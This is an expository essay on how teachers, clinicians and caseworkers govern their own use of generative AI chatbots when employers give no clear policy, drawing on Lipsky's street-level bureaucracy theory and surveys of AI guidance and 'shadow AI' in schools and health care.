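# How Frontline Professionals Govern Their Own Use of AI When There Is No Formal Policy

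## Street-level bureaucracy and the arrival of AI chatbots in frontline work

Many teachers, clinicians and caseworkers use artificial intelligence (AI) at work without any rules from their employer about it. They decide for themselves which tool to use, what to type into it and how carefully to read the output. Often the tool is a chatbot, a program that takes requests and replies in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Chatbots are a type of generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other material on request. A teacher can ask a chatbot for the same reading exercise at three levels of difficulty. A social worker can paste in rough notes from a home visit and get back something that looks like a finished report.

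The theory that best explains how frontline workers behave comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make public policy as well as carry it out, because they decide about one person after another in offices and classrooms where nobody senior is watching.

### Lipsky's argument

Lipsky defines a street-level bureaucrat as a public service worker who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion on the job, meaning room to choose between courses of action within the applicable rules. His typical examples are teachers, police officers, social workers, judges, public lawyers and health workers. The definition depends on the work, not the job title, so a police officer on routine clerical duty is not a street-level bureaucrat.

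Frontline workers keep this kind of discretion even in heavily regulated offices, and adding rules does not reliably reduce it. Welfare departments in Lipsky's day had encyclopedic rulebooks that kept changing, so caseworkers could follow only the most basic eligibility rules and had to choose among the rest. Police officers cannot arrest everyone they see breaking a law, so they must choose whom to arrest. Managers cannot script encounters with the public either, because situations vary too much and people want a teacher or a judge to respond to the particular person in front of them.

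Lipsky argues that how workers use this freedom depends on their working conditions, beginning with scarcity. There are too many pupils, patients or cases for the time available, and extra money does not solve the problem because demand for a free and useful service grows to meet the supply. He compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, where engineers added lanes to relieve the rush hour, but the lanes attracted more drivers until traffic was as slow as before. In his example of a legal aid office, five lawyers have eighty cases each but can actively work on only twenty. When a sixth lawyer joins, the caseload falls to about 66 each, but every lawyer still works on twenty. The office helps more people without giving each client more of a lawyer's time. By the same reasoning, a tool that halved the paperwork would tend to bring in more cases and leave the quality of each encounter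 about the same.

These services also have vague or conflicting goals. A school is supposed to teach basic skills, pass on social values and supply employers with trained workers. A welfare office is supposed to support people's incomes and to reduce their dependence on support. Legislators often pass such conflicts down to the agency unresolved. Without an agreed goal, managers have no good measure of success, so they count what they can, such as arrests, home visits and closed cases. Workers then adjust their behaviour to suit these measures. Lipsky cites a study of an employment agency by the sociologist Peter Blau. When the agency began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, they turned their attention to the people who were easiest to place.

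Clients have little power to correct any of this because they cannot easily go elsewhere. A family that dislikes the local school can move only if it has the money, and someone with no other income has to deal with the welfare office as it is. An agency loses little when it disappoints such people, since others are waiting to take their place. Lipsky drew a further consequence that bears on how workers pick up new habits. Street-level bureaucrats' idea of the job depends mostly on the good opinion of colleagues, who know the pressures at first hand, and only slightly on that of clients.

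Supervisors cannot watch every encounter. Principals in most American schools of the time rarely visited classrooms, and when they did, they gave teachers enough notice to stage a performance. Dismissing or demoting someone was slow and costly, and managers depended on their staff's goodwill to get the work done. Lipsky thought workers pay attention to the agency policies that carry serious sanctions and otherwise work as they prefer. He added that sanctions have to be few, because treating everything as a priority defeats the purpose of setting priorities.

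Conscientious workers in this position still want to do a decent job, so they develop routines. Some are habits, such as a standard way of opening an interview. Others are mental shortcuts, such as the rough categories experienced workers sort people into within a minute of meeting them. Workers also lower their expectations of what the job can achieve, or come to think of some clients as beyond help, which makes the gap between ideal and practice easier to live with.

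The theory is best known for the originality of its last step, where Lipsky argued that the routines of frontline workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If the teachers in a school informally sort seven-year-olds by ability, that is the school's policy as far as the children are concerned, even if no school board ever voted on it. Managers often can't object, because the agency depends on these shortcuts to keep running.

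Two of Lipsky's cases show how this works, with opposite moral implications. The hospitals of the Veterans Administration, which treated former American soldiers, were not allowed to treat outpatients unless they needed tests before an expected admission. Very few of the patients treated under this exception were ever admitted. When the administration finally allowed outpatient care, one hospital's new programme took 148 patients in its first five months, while the number in the pre-admission category fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved directly from the pre-admission category to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that doctors had been using the exception to provide the treatment they thought right. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to explain otherwise.

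In 1968, the Boston housing authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its projects by no longer letting staff choose applicants' flats. Many employees objected, and they were especially protective of the elderly white tenants they had always favoured. They stretched the provisions for exceptions and told preferred applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing and reappeared when convenient, and the rule failed. Housing officials used the same freedom that let doctors serve their patients to maintain a racial preference, and the people at the top could see little of what was going on in either place.

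Lipsky said explicitly that his analysis depends on the conditions he listed. Lawyers in an office that took only four or five cases at a time, for example, would behave differently. His evidence also comes mainly from American cities in the 1960s and 1970s, so whether the theory fits a given school or clinic today needs to be checked.

### Three ways of coping

Coping is the usual term for the routines and shortcuts workers use when demand exceeds their time. Researchers used the word loosely for decades. *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the literature from 1981 to 2014 and grouped ways of coping into three families, in which workers move towards clients, away from them or against them. *Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances* (Tummers, 2015), a policy brief on the same research, gives an everyday example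 of each. A social worker moves towards an unemployed client by giving the client some of her own money for food. A police officer moves away from a visitor by saying that the office is very busy and to come back tomorrow. A teacher moves against pupils by strictly enforcing a phone ban and sending everyone with a phone straight to the office.

The share of coping behaviour in each family differs by profession. The table gives the shares Tummers calculated from the literature.

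| Profession | Towards clients | Away from clients | Against clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Healthcare professionals | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Social workers | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Police officers | 37% | 22% | 41% |

Tummers took these results as evidence against the stereotype of the lazy bureaucrat, since most workers under pressure make an extra effort for the people they serve. This holds for teachers and clinicians but is less certain for social workers, who moved away from clients slightly more often than towards them. The percentages also count instances that researchers chose to write up, so they are a poor guide to how often a social worker does any of these things in an ordinary week.

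*Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), a review of 165 studies, adds a fourth family to the scheme, "moving with clients", in which workers deliberately involve clients in delivering the service. It also links most coping behaviour to the organisation and its surroundings and finds little connection with workers' personal characteristics, which supports Lipsky's decision to study working conditions rather than character. *Street-level bureaucrats’ cognitive coping during public service delivery* (Edri-Peer and Cohen, 2026) reviews 129 studies of the mental side of coping, including compassion, emotional detachment and sorting people into categories, and connects these habits of thought to workers' actions.

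Workers can use chatbots in several of these families of coping. A teacher who uses one to simplify a text for a struggling pupil moves towards that pupil, while a caseworker who uses one to write stock replies and avoid a difficult phone call moves away from the client. But much chatbot use happens when no client is present, and the 2015 definition covers only what workers do when dealing with clients. It therefore excludes a teacher planning lessons at home, though the looser sense of coping, which is closer to Lipsky's, includes her.

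### Teachers, doctors and caseworkers

Caseworkers fit the theory of street-level bureaucracy most closely because they work for a public agency, under many rules, with clients who have nowhere else to go. Teachers fit it almost as well. A state school teacher has a crowded class, works mostly unobserved, and makes dozens of small decisions a day about who gets attention.

Doctors and nurses meet the main criteria for street-level bureaucrats. They deal with people directly, under time pressure, and their decisions largely determine what each patient receives. Lipsky used hospital doctors and emergency rooms as examples, and Tummers lists physicians among street-level bureaucrats. The category fits less well when doctors are not state employees, as many general practitioners are not, or when patients have alternatives because they can pay or live near several practices. Lipsky observed that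 private doctors become more attentive when their patients can go elsewhere.

The larger difficulty is that doctors have a professional code. Lipsky's welfare clerk has discretion because the rules are unworkable and the supervisor is elsewhere, whereas a doctor is meant to have discretion, which training and a licence confer along with duties that apply whoever the employer is. When an employer says nothing about a new tool, a doctor is therefore less free than a worker without such a code. The doctor can also be more torn. Tummers counts professional codes among the conflicting demands that cause stress at the front line, alongside policy, clients' needs and the worker's own values.

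Lipsky thought professional codes changed practice less than professionals like to believe. He argued that professionals are reluctant to criticise one another, and that formal peer review tends to address only gross misconduct, not routine practice. New recruits learn what is acceptable mainly from their workplace. A hospital doctor, for example, soon has to balance commitment to the patient against the hospital's organisational needs. This was his judgement of the professions' record, without a measured comparison to support it, but it gives a reason to look at what clinicians do with an AI tool as well as what their code requires. Teachers and nurses fall somewhere between clerks and doctors, with shorter training and less autonomy than doctors. "Frontline professional" is a convenient everyday term for all these workers, whoever employs them.

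### When employers chose the technology

For decades, public agencies decided which computer systems to buy or build, and their staff used what they were given. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argued that this process was shifting discretion in some large agencies from frontline staff to the people who designed the software.

One of their two cases was the Dutch system of student grants. In its early form, officials judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They estimated the earnings of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. On occasion, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could afford to pay for a degree. Officials also knew many of their students and rang to ask how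 they were getting on.

The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. Computers required information in a standard form, so as they took over more steps and applicants multiplied, the department had to turn more of its judgement into fixed criteria. Bovens and Zouridis called the result a screen-level bureaucracy. Officials still handled cases, but through electronic forms and decision trees that left them little to decide. In the next stage, the system-level bureaucracy, software handles nearly all decisions and the caseworker disappears. System analysts and software designers now matter most, because whoever writes the rule for calculating parental income decides thousands of cases in advance.

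The change removed the reasoning about sewing and cars. It also raised a new worry about accountability, because courts and legislatures had spent a century learning to restrain officials at the counter and had no comparable control over programmers. Bovens and Zouridis asked how anyone could guarantee fairness in difficult cases that the programmers had not foreseen.

Their argument applies less well to classrooms and consulting rooms. Their two cases were student grants and traffic fines, which a computer can decide from a few recorded facts. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not ready to hand teaching, nursing, policing and judging over to machines and programmed formats, and workers in those fields still had discretion when chatbots appeared.

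### When workers chose it

Workers can start using chatbots without asking anybody, because chatbots run in an ordinary web browser and many are free. In the MIT Teaching Systems Lab's *A Guide to AI in Schools* (2025), Justin Reich and colleagues call generative AI an "arrival technology". Schools choose to acquire most new technology, such as laptops, but teachers and students simply began using generative AI, and schools had to work out a response afterwards.

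This reverses the shift that Bovens and Zouridis described. A Dutch grants official could not choose how the software weighed a father's income, but a teacher with a chatbot chooses whether to use it, for which tasks, with what information about which pupils, and whether to check the answer. This discretion over the tool adds to the discretion she already had, and she exercises it where supervision was always weakest.

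The company that builds a chatbot still has some influence, because it shapes how the chatbot tends to answer and what it declines to do. A worker who copies out a draft without reading it adopts those choices. But the programmers of the grants system were translating a particular Dutch law for the agency that had to apply it, while a chatbot's developer builds for the general public and may never have heard of the school or benefits office where someone is using the product. Bovens and Zouridis worried that the connection between the law and the software was too hard to inspect, but with a chatbot there may be no such connection.

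The line between the two routes has since blurred. Kappan, an American magazine for educators, described AI features that appear in products a school chose years ago, such as Google Docs or the record system Infinite Campus. An employer can therefore supply its staff with generative AI without deciding to.

The first broad measurement of bottom-up use of generative AI in British public services dates from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. In *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector*, Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 938 people who worked in the National Health Service (NHS), social care, the emergency services, schools and universities. They found that 22% used generative AI in their work and 45% knew of its use in their area of work. Use was highest in universities (36%), followed by schools (about 30%), the NHS (17%), the emergency services (12%)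 and social care (11%). Nearly six in ten users used it daily or weekly.

The survey also asked about the kinds of AI that employers typically install. About 10% of respondents used systems that support decisions, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and about 9% used systems that process images or sound, such as facial recognition. Generative AI, which workers could start using on their own, was more widely used than either within a year of its public release. Among its users, 63% named ChatGPT and 5% named Google's Bard, the next most common product.

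Bright and colleagues interpreted this in Lipsky's terms, as a change driven from below by the needs of street-level bureaucrats, and some of the answers support that reading. One respondent gave an example of coping when they wrote, "I use ChatGPT, when I am overwhelmed with work." NHS staff estimated that they spent almost half their time on bureaucracy and thought that AI could bring this below 30%. The lower figure is a hope, not a measurement of time saved, and Lipsky's example of the legal aid office is a reason to doubt that any time saved would go to patients.

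Only 32% thought that their workplace had clear guidance on generative AI. Bright and colleagues present this as a share of respondents, but according to their description of the procedure, they asked only people who said they used generative AI, so the figure appears to describe those 209 users and not all 938 participants. If so, it is more significant, because these people were already using the tools. Some official guidance did exist by then, including advice to civil servants and a document on AI in education, so a lack of clear guidance at work did not always mean a lack of government guidance. In the same survey, 61% of users trusted what the tools produced, but only 53% said they understood who was accountable for it.

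Bright and colleagues acknowledge limits in their sample. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and its users are probably more at ease with new software than the average nurse. The survey also recorded where people worked but not their jobs. A respondent from a school might teach or might run its computers, and one of those who described using ChatGPT was an IT technician. The 22% is best read as a starting point, perhaps a slightly high one for November 2023, and use has grown since then.

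## What counts as having no policy

People who report that their employer has no policy on AI may be describing quite different workplaces. Senior staff may never have raised the subject, or a policy may have been on the intranet for a year with few staff opening it. "No policy" can refer to at least six situations, and in only one of them has the employer given no instruction or advice of any kind.

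### Six situations

Streator Township High School in Illinois gave its staff almost no guidance on AI in the spring of 2026. Langreo (2026), in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*, reported that the school had no written policy or official instruction. By then, at least seven American states required school districts to write AI policies, and most state education departments had published advice, but Illinois had not. The school's leaders were waiting for the state board because they did not want to write a full policy and then have to start again. A few teachers experimented in the meantime, while others held off because they did not know what was acceptable. Some general practitioners also report that their employers have told them nothing about AI.

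An employer may also have an AI policy that its staff don't know about. HMP Global Learning Network's *Survey Finds Widespread Use of Shadow AI in US Health Care* describes how this can happen in hospitals that use AI scribes, programs that record and transcribe a consultation and draft the official note. Clinicians who have learned the rules for the scribe may believe that they know the hospital's AI policy. Such a doctor could put a question about a patient to a public chatbot without realising that a wider policy covers it. The doctor's question therefore counts as "unguided use", meaning use of AI at work for which the worker knows of no guidance from the employer, even though writing another policy would not help.

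Louisiana's education department published guidance in August 2024, and the principal of Denham Springs Junior High told Langreo that it made acceptable uses easy to recognise. For his staff, the decision became "whether I want to use this, not whether I can". This counts as having a policy even though each teacher still chooses, because someone with authority has considered the matter and delegated the decision. A teacher can also point to the guidance if a parent complains. However, Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD, an organisation that trains teachers, said that state documents tend to be too broad for classroom use unless districts translate them.

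Rules from different bodies conflict when nobody can follow both, which is less common than it seems. If a ministry permits teachers to use AI and a school forbids it, a teacher can comply with both by not using it. But suppose a clinic tells its doctors to use an AI scribe in every consultation, their professional body requires the patient's consent, and a patient refuses. The doctor has to break one of the rules and must decide alone which to break, much as a teacher decides alone about using AI in a school that has no rules on it.

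Many employers have a general rule on privacy or acceptable use of computers that never mentions AI. A child protection department in the Australian state of Victoria had only a general technology policy of this kind when one of its workers entered details of a case into ChatGPT. An employer with only such a rule lacks a policy for some uses of AI but not others. A rule against sharing clients' information with outsiders covers typing it into a public chatbot. But it does not cover whether a chatbot may draft an assessment from anonymous notes, or how closely a caseworker should check the draft.

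Finally, an employer may ban AI and not enforce the ban. *Most teachers reluctant to use AI for learning and assessment*, from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, quotes a computer science teacher whose school did not allow staff to create lessons with AI. Senior leaders there feared that it would replace teachers. A ban like this is hard to police, because a worksheet made at home with a chatbot looks like any other. If leaders never check, teachers face little threat of a sanction, and practice may come to resemble that of a school with no rule, as Lipsky's theory would predict. But a teacher who uses AI despite the ban still has reason to hide it from colleagues who might have spotted a mistake, and the school can discipline her for it if something goes wrong.

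### What still binds a worker without an AI policy

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor wrote that a typical problem in computer ethics arises from a "policy vacuum". Computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices, for which policies either do not exist or seem inadequate. He traced this to the "logical malleability" of computers, meaning that people can shape them to carry out any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. New uses therefore keep appearing before there are rules for them. Shaping a computer to a new use mostly took a programmer in 1985, but a teacher can now do it by typing a request.

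Moor added that a conceptual vacuum often accompanies the policy vacuum. In his example, before lawmakers could write a rule to protect computer programs, they had to decide whether a program was an expression of an idea (traditionally protected by copyright), a process (protected by patents), or an idea that nobody owns. Schools face a similar difficulty when a teacher pastes a pupil's essay into a chatbot. They hardly need a rule if this is like saving the essay in a word processor, but if it is like handing the essay to an outside company, they may need a contract with that company first.

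He also set a limit on the idea, which people who borrow the phrase tend to leave out. If a burglar steals office equipment that happens to include computers, there is no vacuum, because the law of theft already applies. Similarly, existing duties of confidentiality cover a social worker who pastes a client's name and medical history into a public chatbot. Perhaps a closer comparison is Moor's case of a bank programmer who diverted leftover fractions of a cent from customers' interest into his own account. This was ordinary stealing, but it raised a new question of how to detect and prevent it. Employers likewise have rules on confidential information but often cannot see what their staff type into a browser.

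In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) reached a compatible view by studying judges and officials. He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only as "an area left open by a surrounding belt of restriction". Discretion therefore depends on the standards surrounding a choice. For a teacher whose school has never mentioned AI, these include the curriculum, the examination rules and privacy law. British data protection law applies to personal data whatever software handles it, and American federal law restricts the disclosure of pupils' education records and patients' health information. These laws place most of their duties on organisations, which pass them on to staff through contracts and training. But professional codes bind doctors and nurses personally, and a nurse who signs a record answers for its accuracy even if software drafted it.

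Dworkin distinguished three senses of discretion, and a worker without an AI policy can have all of them in a single day:

- **Judgement in applying a standard.** A nurse must keep accurate records, but she has to judge how much checking of a machine's draft that requires.
- **The final say.** A teacher may give a mark that nobody will review, although the marking scheme still governs it.
- **Discretion in the strong sense.** The authority has set no standard for the decision at all. Whether to plan a lesson on volcanoes with a chatbot is usually a choice of this type.

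Dworkin thought that even a person with strong discretion can be criticized for acting irrationally, unfairly or ineffectively. A teacher who hands out a chatbot-written worksheet that gives the wrong date for the eruption of Vesuvius has done the job badly, even without breaking any rule about AI.

### Whether more rules mean less discretion

Evans and Harris argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* (2004) that more rules may create more discretion, although Dworkin's image makes it natural to assume that every new rule shrinks the hole. They were answering writers who believed managers had taken control of British social work. One of these, David Howe, had argued in 1991 that managers, policies and legislation determined everything substantial in the job and left social workers to decide little more than matters of style.

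Evans and Harris replied that someone has to decide which rule applies. In their example, a person with mental health problems refuses to go into hospital. One social worker may see a refusal of necessary treatment and turn to the Mental Health Act. Another may see a criticism of the hospital and a demand for help at home, which falls under community care law. Social workers have this choice only because there are two statutes.

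Even after a worker has chosen which rule to follow, that rule can be vague or contradictory. In 1997, the House of Lords ruled that local authorities could take their resources into account when assessing a person's need. The Department of Health then told them not to use the judgment as an excuse for deciding on resources alone. Frontline staff had to work out what "need" meant. Evans and Harris add that such vagueness can be useful to politicians and senior managers, who can present a procedure as strict, tolerate departures from it, and blame the frontline worker when one goes wrong. Workers sometimes prefer strictness too, because they can avoid responsibility for a painful decision by insisting that the rules leave them no choice.

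These examples show that extra rules can widen discretion, but not how often they do. Some of the evidence that Evans and Harris discuss suggests that rules can narrow it. One local authority introduced a standard grid for scoring clients' risks and needs, and an audit of 307 cases found that staff applied it very consistently. Evans and Harris suggested that staff might have been bending the rules consistently to get people help, and cited anecdotes in support. They may be right, but the audit doesn't support their argument if inconsistent scores would also have fit it. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, which draws mainly on research about teachers and social workers, concluded that frontline professionals' capacity to make their own rules had become much less influential than before.

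The argument applies best where rules overlap and depend on undefined words, and less well to a single audited standard. Most schools have few AI rules that could overlap. In the *Technology in schools survey 2024 to 2025* (2025) from England's Department for Education, a secondary school leader said the school had banned staff from entering any student data into AI tools but let them use the tools to adapt lessons and texts. A teacher there may still wonder whether a description of an unnamed child's reading difficulties counts as student data. Without the rule, she would also have to decide about names and test scores. A first rule on AI therefore probably does narrow discretion. The paradox becomes more likely as the school, the examination board and the department each add their own rules.

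### What American teachers have been told

*Teaching for Tomorrow* (2026), by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, provides the most detailed measurement of the guidance that frontline staff receive. It surveyed 2,069 American public school teachers from a nationally representative panel between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The use of this panel makes the results more dependable than those of the 2023 British survey by Bright and colleagues. For each of ten tasks, teachers reported whether they had received formal guidance on using AI, informal guidance such as verbal advice or shared norms, or none.

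Only 18% of teachers had formal guidance on at least one task, while 48% had only informal guidance and 34% had none. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman, 2026), Gallup's article on the results, adds that fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance on any particular task. So even teachers with formal guidance often had it for only part of their work.

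The table shows how guidance varied across four of the tasks. The 71% figure for coaching comes from Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026), a news report on the same survey.

| Task | Teachers with no guidance | Share of guided teachers whose guidance encouraged AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Getting feedback or coaching on one's own teaching | 71% | 30% |
| One-to-one instruction or tutoring | 69% | 35% |
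| Grading and giving feedback to students | 58% | 36% |
| Making worksheets and assignments | 47% | 54% |

Of these tasks, teachers had the most guidance on making worksheets, which they can read before any pupil sees them, and much less on tutoring, where a mistake could reach a child directly.

Malek Ash and Senseman report that most guidance neither encourages nor discourages the use of AI, which holds for grading but not for lesson preparation. Among teachers with guidance on using AI for grading, 54% said that it took neither side and 10% said that it discouraged them, the highest rate for any task. About four in five teachers therefore had either no guidance on grading with AI (58%) or guidance that left the decision to them. But most teachers with guidance on adapting materials to individual pupils (58%), making worksheets (54%) or preparing to teach (53%) said that it encouraged them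 to use AI.

Formal guidance was also more favourable to AI use than informal guidance. Among teachers with formal guidance, 69% said it encouraged using AI to make student materials, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. The schools most enthusiastic about AI may have been the first to write policies, so this difference does not show that writing a policy makes a school more welcoming to AI.

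Teachers in poorer schools received less guidance. In the wealthiest schools, where at most a quarter of pupils receive subsidised lunches, 59% of teachers had some guidance on making worksheets with AI. The figure was 49% where more than three quarters receive them. RAND, an American research organisation, had found a wider relative gap among principals in the 2023–24 school year, when 25% in the lowest-poverty schools reported any guidance on AI, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. Gallup found few differences by subject or grade level.

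Gallup's survey is a good measure of how much of teachers' work with AI goes unguided, but the 34% is not an estimate of how many schools have no policy. Gallup asked teachers what guidance they had received for specific purposes. A teacher could truthfully answer "none" because her school had issued no guidance, because she had never seen its policy, or because the policy covered privacy but not tutoring.

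### Why managers and staff disagree about whether a policy exists

Surveys of managers tend to find more policies than surveys of staff. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026) reports RAND figures from 2025 in which 45% of American principals, but only 34% of teachers, said their school or district had a policy. Some of the gap may come from the wording, because the principals were asked about any AI policy and the teachers only about policies on AI and academic integrity.

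Even among managers, the answer depends on what researchers ask. In the Department for Education's technology survey, 73% of school leaders reported restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI in lessons, and 34% reported restrictions on teachers' use of it for planning. Yet only 22% of the staff in charge of schools' IT said their school had a policy on safe and appropriate use, and another 23% did not know. The interviews help explain the difference. Some schools had guidance but no policy, and in others the leaders had made clear that they discouraged AI and so saw no need for a written policy. A teacher at such a school could reasonably say either that it has no policy or that it has a strict one.

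Staff may report that they have no AI policy when one exists but has not reached them. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026, 49% of teachers in English state schools said their school had no AI policy for either staff or students, while 31% said it had both. The union presented the 49% as half of schools, but it is a share of teachers, some of whom may not have known about their school's policy. BCS's *Secondary School Teachers' Use of AI* (2024) indicates how large that group might be, since 17% of the teachers surveyed did not know what policy their school had, if any. In the same survey, 41% said their school had no agreed approach. Education Week (2025) found that 60% of 990 American teachers, principals and district administrators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them, but these could include people whose district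 had no policy.

Much of this disagreement has nothing to do with AI. In the January 2026 round of the Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026), a regular survey of school staff in England, 56% of leaders said their school had a flexible working policy for teachers, compared with 33% of teachers. In the December 2025 round, 14% of secondary teachers did not know whether their school formally assessed reading, writing and maths in the lower years, compared with 2% of secondary leaders. Managers write the policies and have to answer for them, whereas a teacher may never need to look one up.

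American hospitals complicate this explanation. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to hospitals, commissioned a survey of 518 people, half of them administrators and half providers (those who treat patients). Among administrators, 30% had helped develop AI policy, compared with 9% of providers. Administrators were also more likely to think that their organisation communicated its policies clearly (42% to 30%, according to HIT Consultant). Digital Health Insights' *Shadow AI* (2026) suggests that this gap may partly be because providers had little part in making the policies. But more providers than administrators said they were aware of the main AI policies (29% to 17%).

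Providers may have been overconfident because they knew the rules for their scribes. Or administrators may have been slower to claim that they knew the main policies because they have a better idea of how many there are. The survey does not show which explanation is right. A better test would be to collect the written policies from a set of hospitals or schools and then ask their staff what they had seen.

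## Why professionals use AI tools nobody gave them

Journalists and software companies use the phrase "shadow AI" for almost any AI tool that staff use without their employer's approval. It covers both a teacher whose school has never mentioned chatbots and a nurse who ignores a written ban. The two may use the tool for different reasons, and they certainly have different reasons for keeping quiet about it.

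### Unguided, unapproved and prohibited use

Unguided use can overlap with unapproved use, which means using a tool the employer has not approved, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. Prohibited use breaks an explicit ban. A teacher who signs up for a chatbot at a school with no rules on AI is using an unapproved tool without guidance. If the school then publishes a list of approved tools without her chatbot on it, she has some guidance, but she may not be able to tell whether the list forbids everything else.

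*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey covering 47 countries, found that 56% of employees who used AI at work reported that they had done so without knowing whether their employer allowed it. The survey covered every kind of job, and the figure includes people who said this had happened only rarely.

Workers can also use a permitted tool in a prohibited way. Staff at New Zealand's Department of Corrections drafted reports on offenders with Copilot Chat, a free chatbot that came with their Microsoft office software. The reports contained personal information, which breached policy, according to Creative HQ, a New Zealand innovation agency. An employer that only kept a list of approved products would miss such cases.

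For doctors in the European Union, regulators matter as well as the employer. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool unauthorised on two grounds: the hospital has not endorsed it, and it has not passed the assessment that European law requires of medical devices. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment needs that assessment, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT have not had it. On this reading, a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a diagnosis is outside the regulations even if the hospital doesn't mind, while one who uses it to reword a staff notice is not. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) compares the practice to off-label prescribing, in which doctors give a drug for a purpose its licence does not cover. The comparison makes the breach seem more familiar, but an off-label drug has at least passed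 safety tests for some other use.

### Workarounds and rule-breaking

Two professionals can break the same rule for opposite reasons, so the worker's purpose matters as well as the employer's position. A workaround is a way of getting a job done despite an obstacle, and it doesn't have to break a rule. *Making AI Work* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes one at a university. A staff member wanted colleagues without technical training to be able to ask Microsoft Copilot about a staff development fund, but the fund's transaction log was heading for more than 35,000 rows a year in a single faculty, more than Copilot could take in. The staff member wrote a program that condensed the log into summaries Copilot could read. This solved the problem but also created an unofficial system outside the university's normal oversight.

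Hospital staff worked around missing technology long before chatbots. Rader and Brownstein recall that clinicians photographed wounds on their own phones and sent the pictures through messaging apps when hospitals had no secure way to share images.

The management scholar Elizabeth Morrison called breaking rules for a client's benefit pro-social rule-breaking. Her definition, which *Psychometric Investigation of the Workplace Social Courage Scale (WSCS)* quotes, requires an employee to break a formal rule on purpose, mainly to help the organisation or someone with a stake in it. The term therefore applies only where a formal rule exists. *Understanding Values in a Large Health Care Organization through Work-Life Narratives* gives a clear example. Hospital staff had sent a patient home with an intravenous line still in place, and the family could not bring him back. An employee went to his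 home and removed the line, although the rules prohibited this.

The same breach is self-interested if the worker commits it mainly for her own benefit, as when a caseworker uses a banned chatbot so she can leave early. According to *Immune moral models*, 60% of the rule-breaking that people reported in Morrison's research had a pro-social motive. The share is probably lower for rule-breaking in general, because people tend to tell researchers about the cases that reflect well on them.

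Even workers who bend rules for clients protect themselves. *Sometimes Resigned, Sometimes Conflicted, and Mostly Risk Averse*, a study of primary care doctors in India, found that a few wrote informal prescriptions when their health centre had run out of a drug, but only for patients they were confident would not complain.

Much AI use falls somewhere between these types. Suppose a hospital has approved an AI scribe for consultations and said nothing about discharge letters. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, a nurse removes the patient's name from her notes, pastes them into a free chatbot and asks for a letter in plain English. This gives the patient a clearer letter and lets the nurse get home on time. It is a workaround, because the obstacle is a lack of time. It is also rule-breaking if the hospital meant its approval of the scribe to exclude other tools. In that case, whether it fits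 Morrison's definition depends on the nurse's main intention, and she may not know whether she did it for the patient or for herself. *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice* found a similar mixture, in which nurses took shortcuts to save time and often spent that time caring for patients.

When a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot to draft a discharge letter, both of them benefit, but if the notes still identify the patient, any harm falls mostly on the patient, who had no say. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, found that nurses justified workarounds when they thought the patient was safe, when they knew the patient well, or when the task was within their own knowledge and skill. The last condition is harder to judge with a chatbot, because an experienced nurse can tell whether the letter is accurate but probably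 doesn't know what the company does with the notes.

### When competitors have AI

*Chat-Up* (Frisch-Aviram, Lotta and de Carvalho, 2025) examined whether street-level bureaucrats intended to use generative pre-trained transformers (GPTs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, even if their public organisation did not allow it, which the paper calls "tech rule-breaking". The study used focus groups of 14 people, then a survey experiment on 279, in which researchers vary the information respondents receive and compare their answers. The workers intended to break the rules when their competitors in the private sector had access to AI tools.

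This result is slightly awkward for Lipsky's theory, because if most clients cannot go elsewhere, a private competitor's software should hardly matter to a public employee. One explanation is that many public services now operate alongside private ones, and Frisch-Aviram and colleagues discuss the result in terms of such hybrid arrangements. Another is that workers compare themselves with others in their field even when their clients can't leave. A state school teacher who hears that private tutors use AI might worry that her pupils will fall behind or that she will look out of date, so the effect of competition is consistent with both pro-social and self-interested motives.

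The experiment was exploratory and fairly small. With 279 people, even a design with only two equal groups would often miss an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The experiment also measured intentions, which are a poor guide to how many people would break a ban. Survey respondents may overstate their willingness to break one because they risk no discipline, or understate it because people dislike admitting to AI use. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites research in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey where little was at stake. If each group misreports to the same degree, these biases affect comparisons between groups less than they affect the overall level. The study is therefore better evidence that competition pushes workers towards breaking a ban than of how many would do so.

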